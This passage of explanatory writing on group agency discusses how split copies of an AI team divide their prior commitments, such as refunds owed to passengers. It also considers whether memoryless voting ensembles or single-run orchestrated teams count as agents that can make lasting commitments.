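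She does have to settle who keeps the team's promises. Suppose the team had promised to refund 40 passengers by Friday, and the promise is in both copies' ledgers. If both copies keep it, the passengers are refunded twice, and if each leaves it to the other, they get nothing. A rule made beforehand could assign all existing promises to A and make B a new team, as companies assign their debts when they split. If the team adopted the rule, the split would be one of its own decisions, and its history would give a reason to count A as the original.

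### Commitments from one run to the next

How a group persists also affects whether it is a group agent at all. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* holds that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments, and a commitment has to outlast the meeting or run that produced it.

A voting ensemble with no memory makes no such commitments. If it recommends seven sailings one Monday and five the next, it has not changed its mind, because it had no earlier view to give up. The developer may call it the same ensemble because it uses the same program and instructions, but these do not give it a point of view of its own. Any continuity from week to week comes from the company that keeps asking the question.

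A team can still be an agent during a single run. An orchestrated team working on a research request may be one. If it saves nothing, its commitments end when it delivers its report. The next day's team may have the same instructions and run on the same model, but if someone asks it to correct a mistake in the report, it will have to read the report as an outsider would.
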